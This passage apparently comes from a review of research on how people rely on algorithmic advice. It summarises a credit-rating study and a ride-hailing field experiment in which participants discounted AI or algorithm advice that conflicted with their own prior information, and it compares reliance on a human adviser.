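When participants also saw the company's credit score from the previous year, they were much more likely to follow the AI if its advice was close to that score. When the two conflicted, they tended to rely on their own judgement. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also describes a field experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023), in which ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when it conflicted with their past experience or with what other drivers were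 doing. In both cases people could reject advice merely because it looked wrong, and a driver who never goes to the recommended place may not find out whether the advice was wrong.

The credit-rating study also had a version with a human adviser. Participants again stayed close to their first estimates, and they favoured their own judgement slightly more than with the AI. This result measures overall reliance, so it doesn't show whether they would have forgiven a particular mistake more readily from the person or from the AI.
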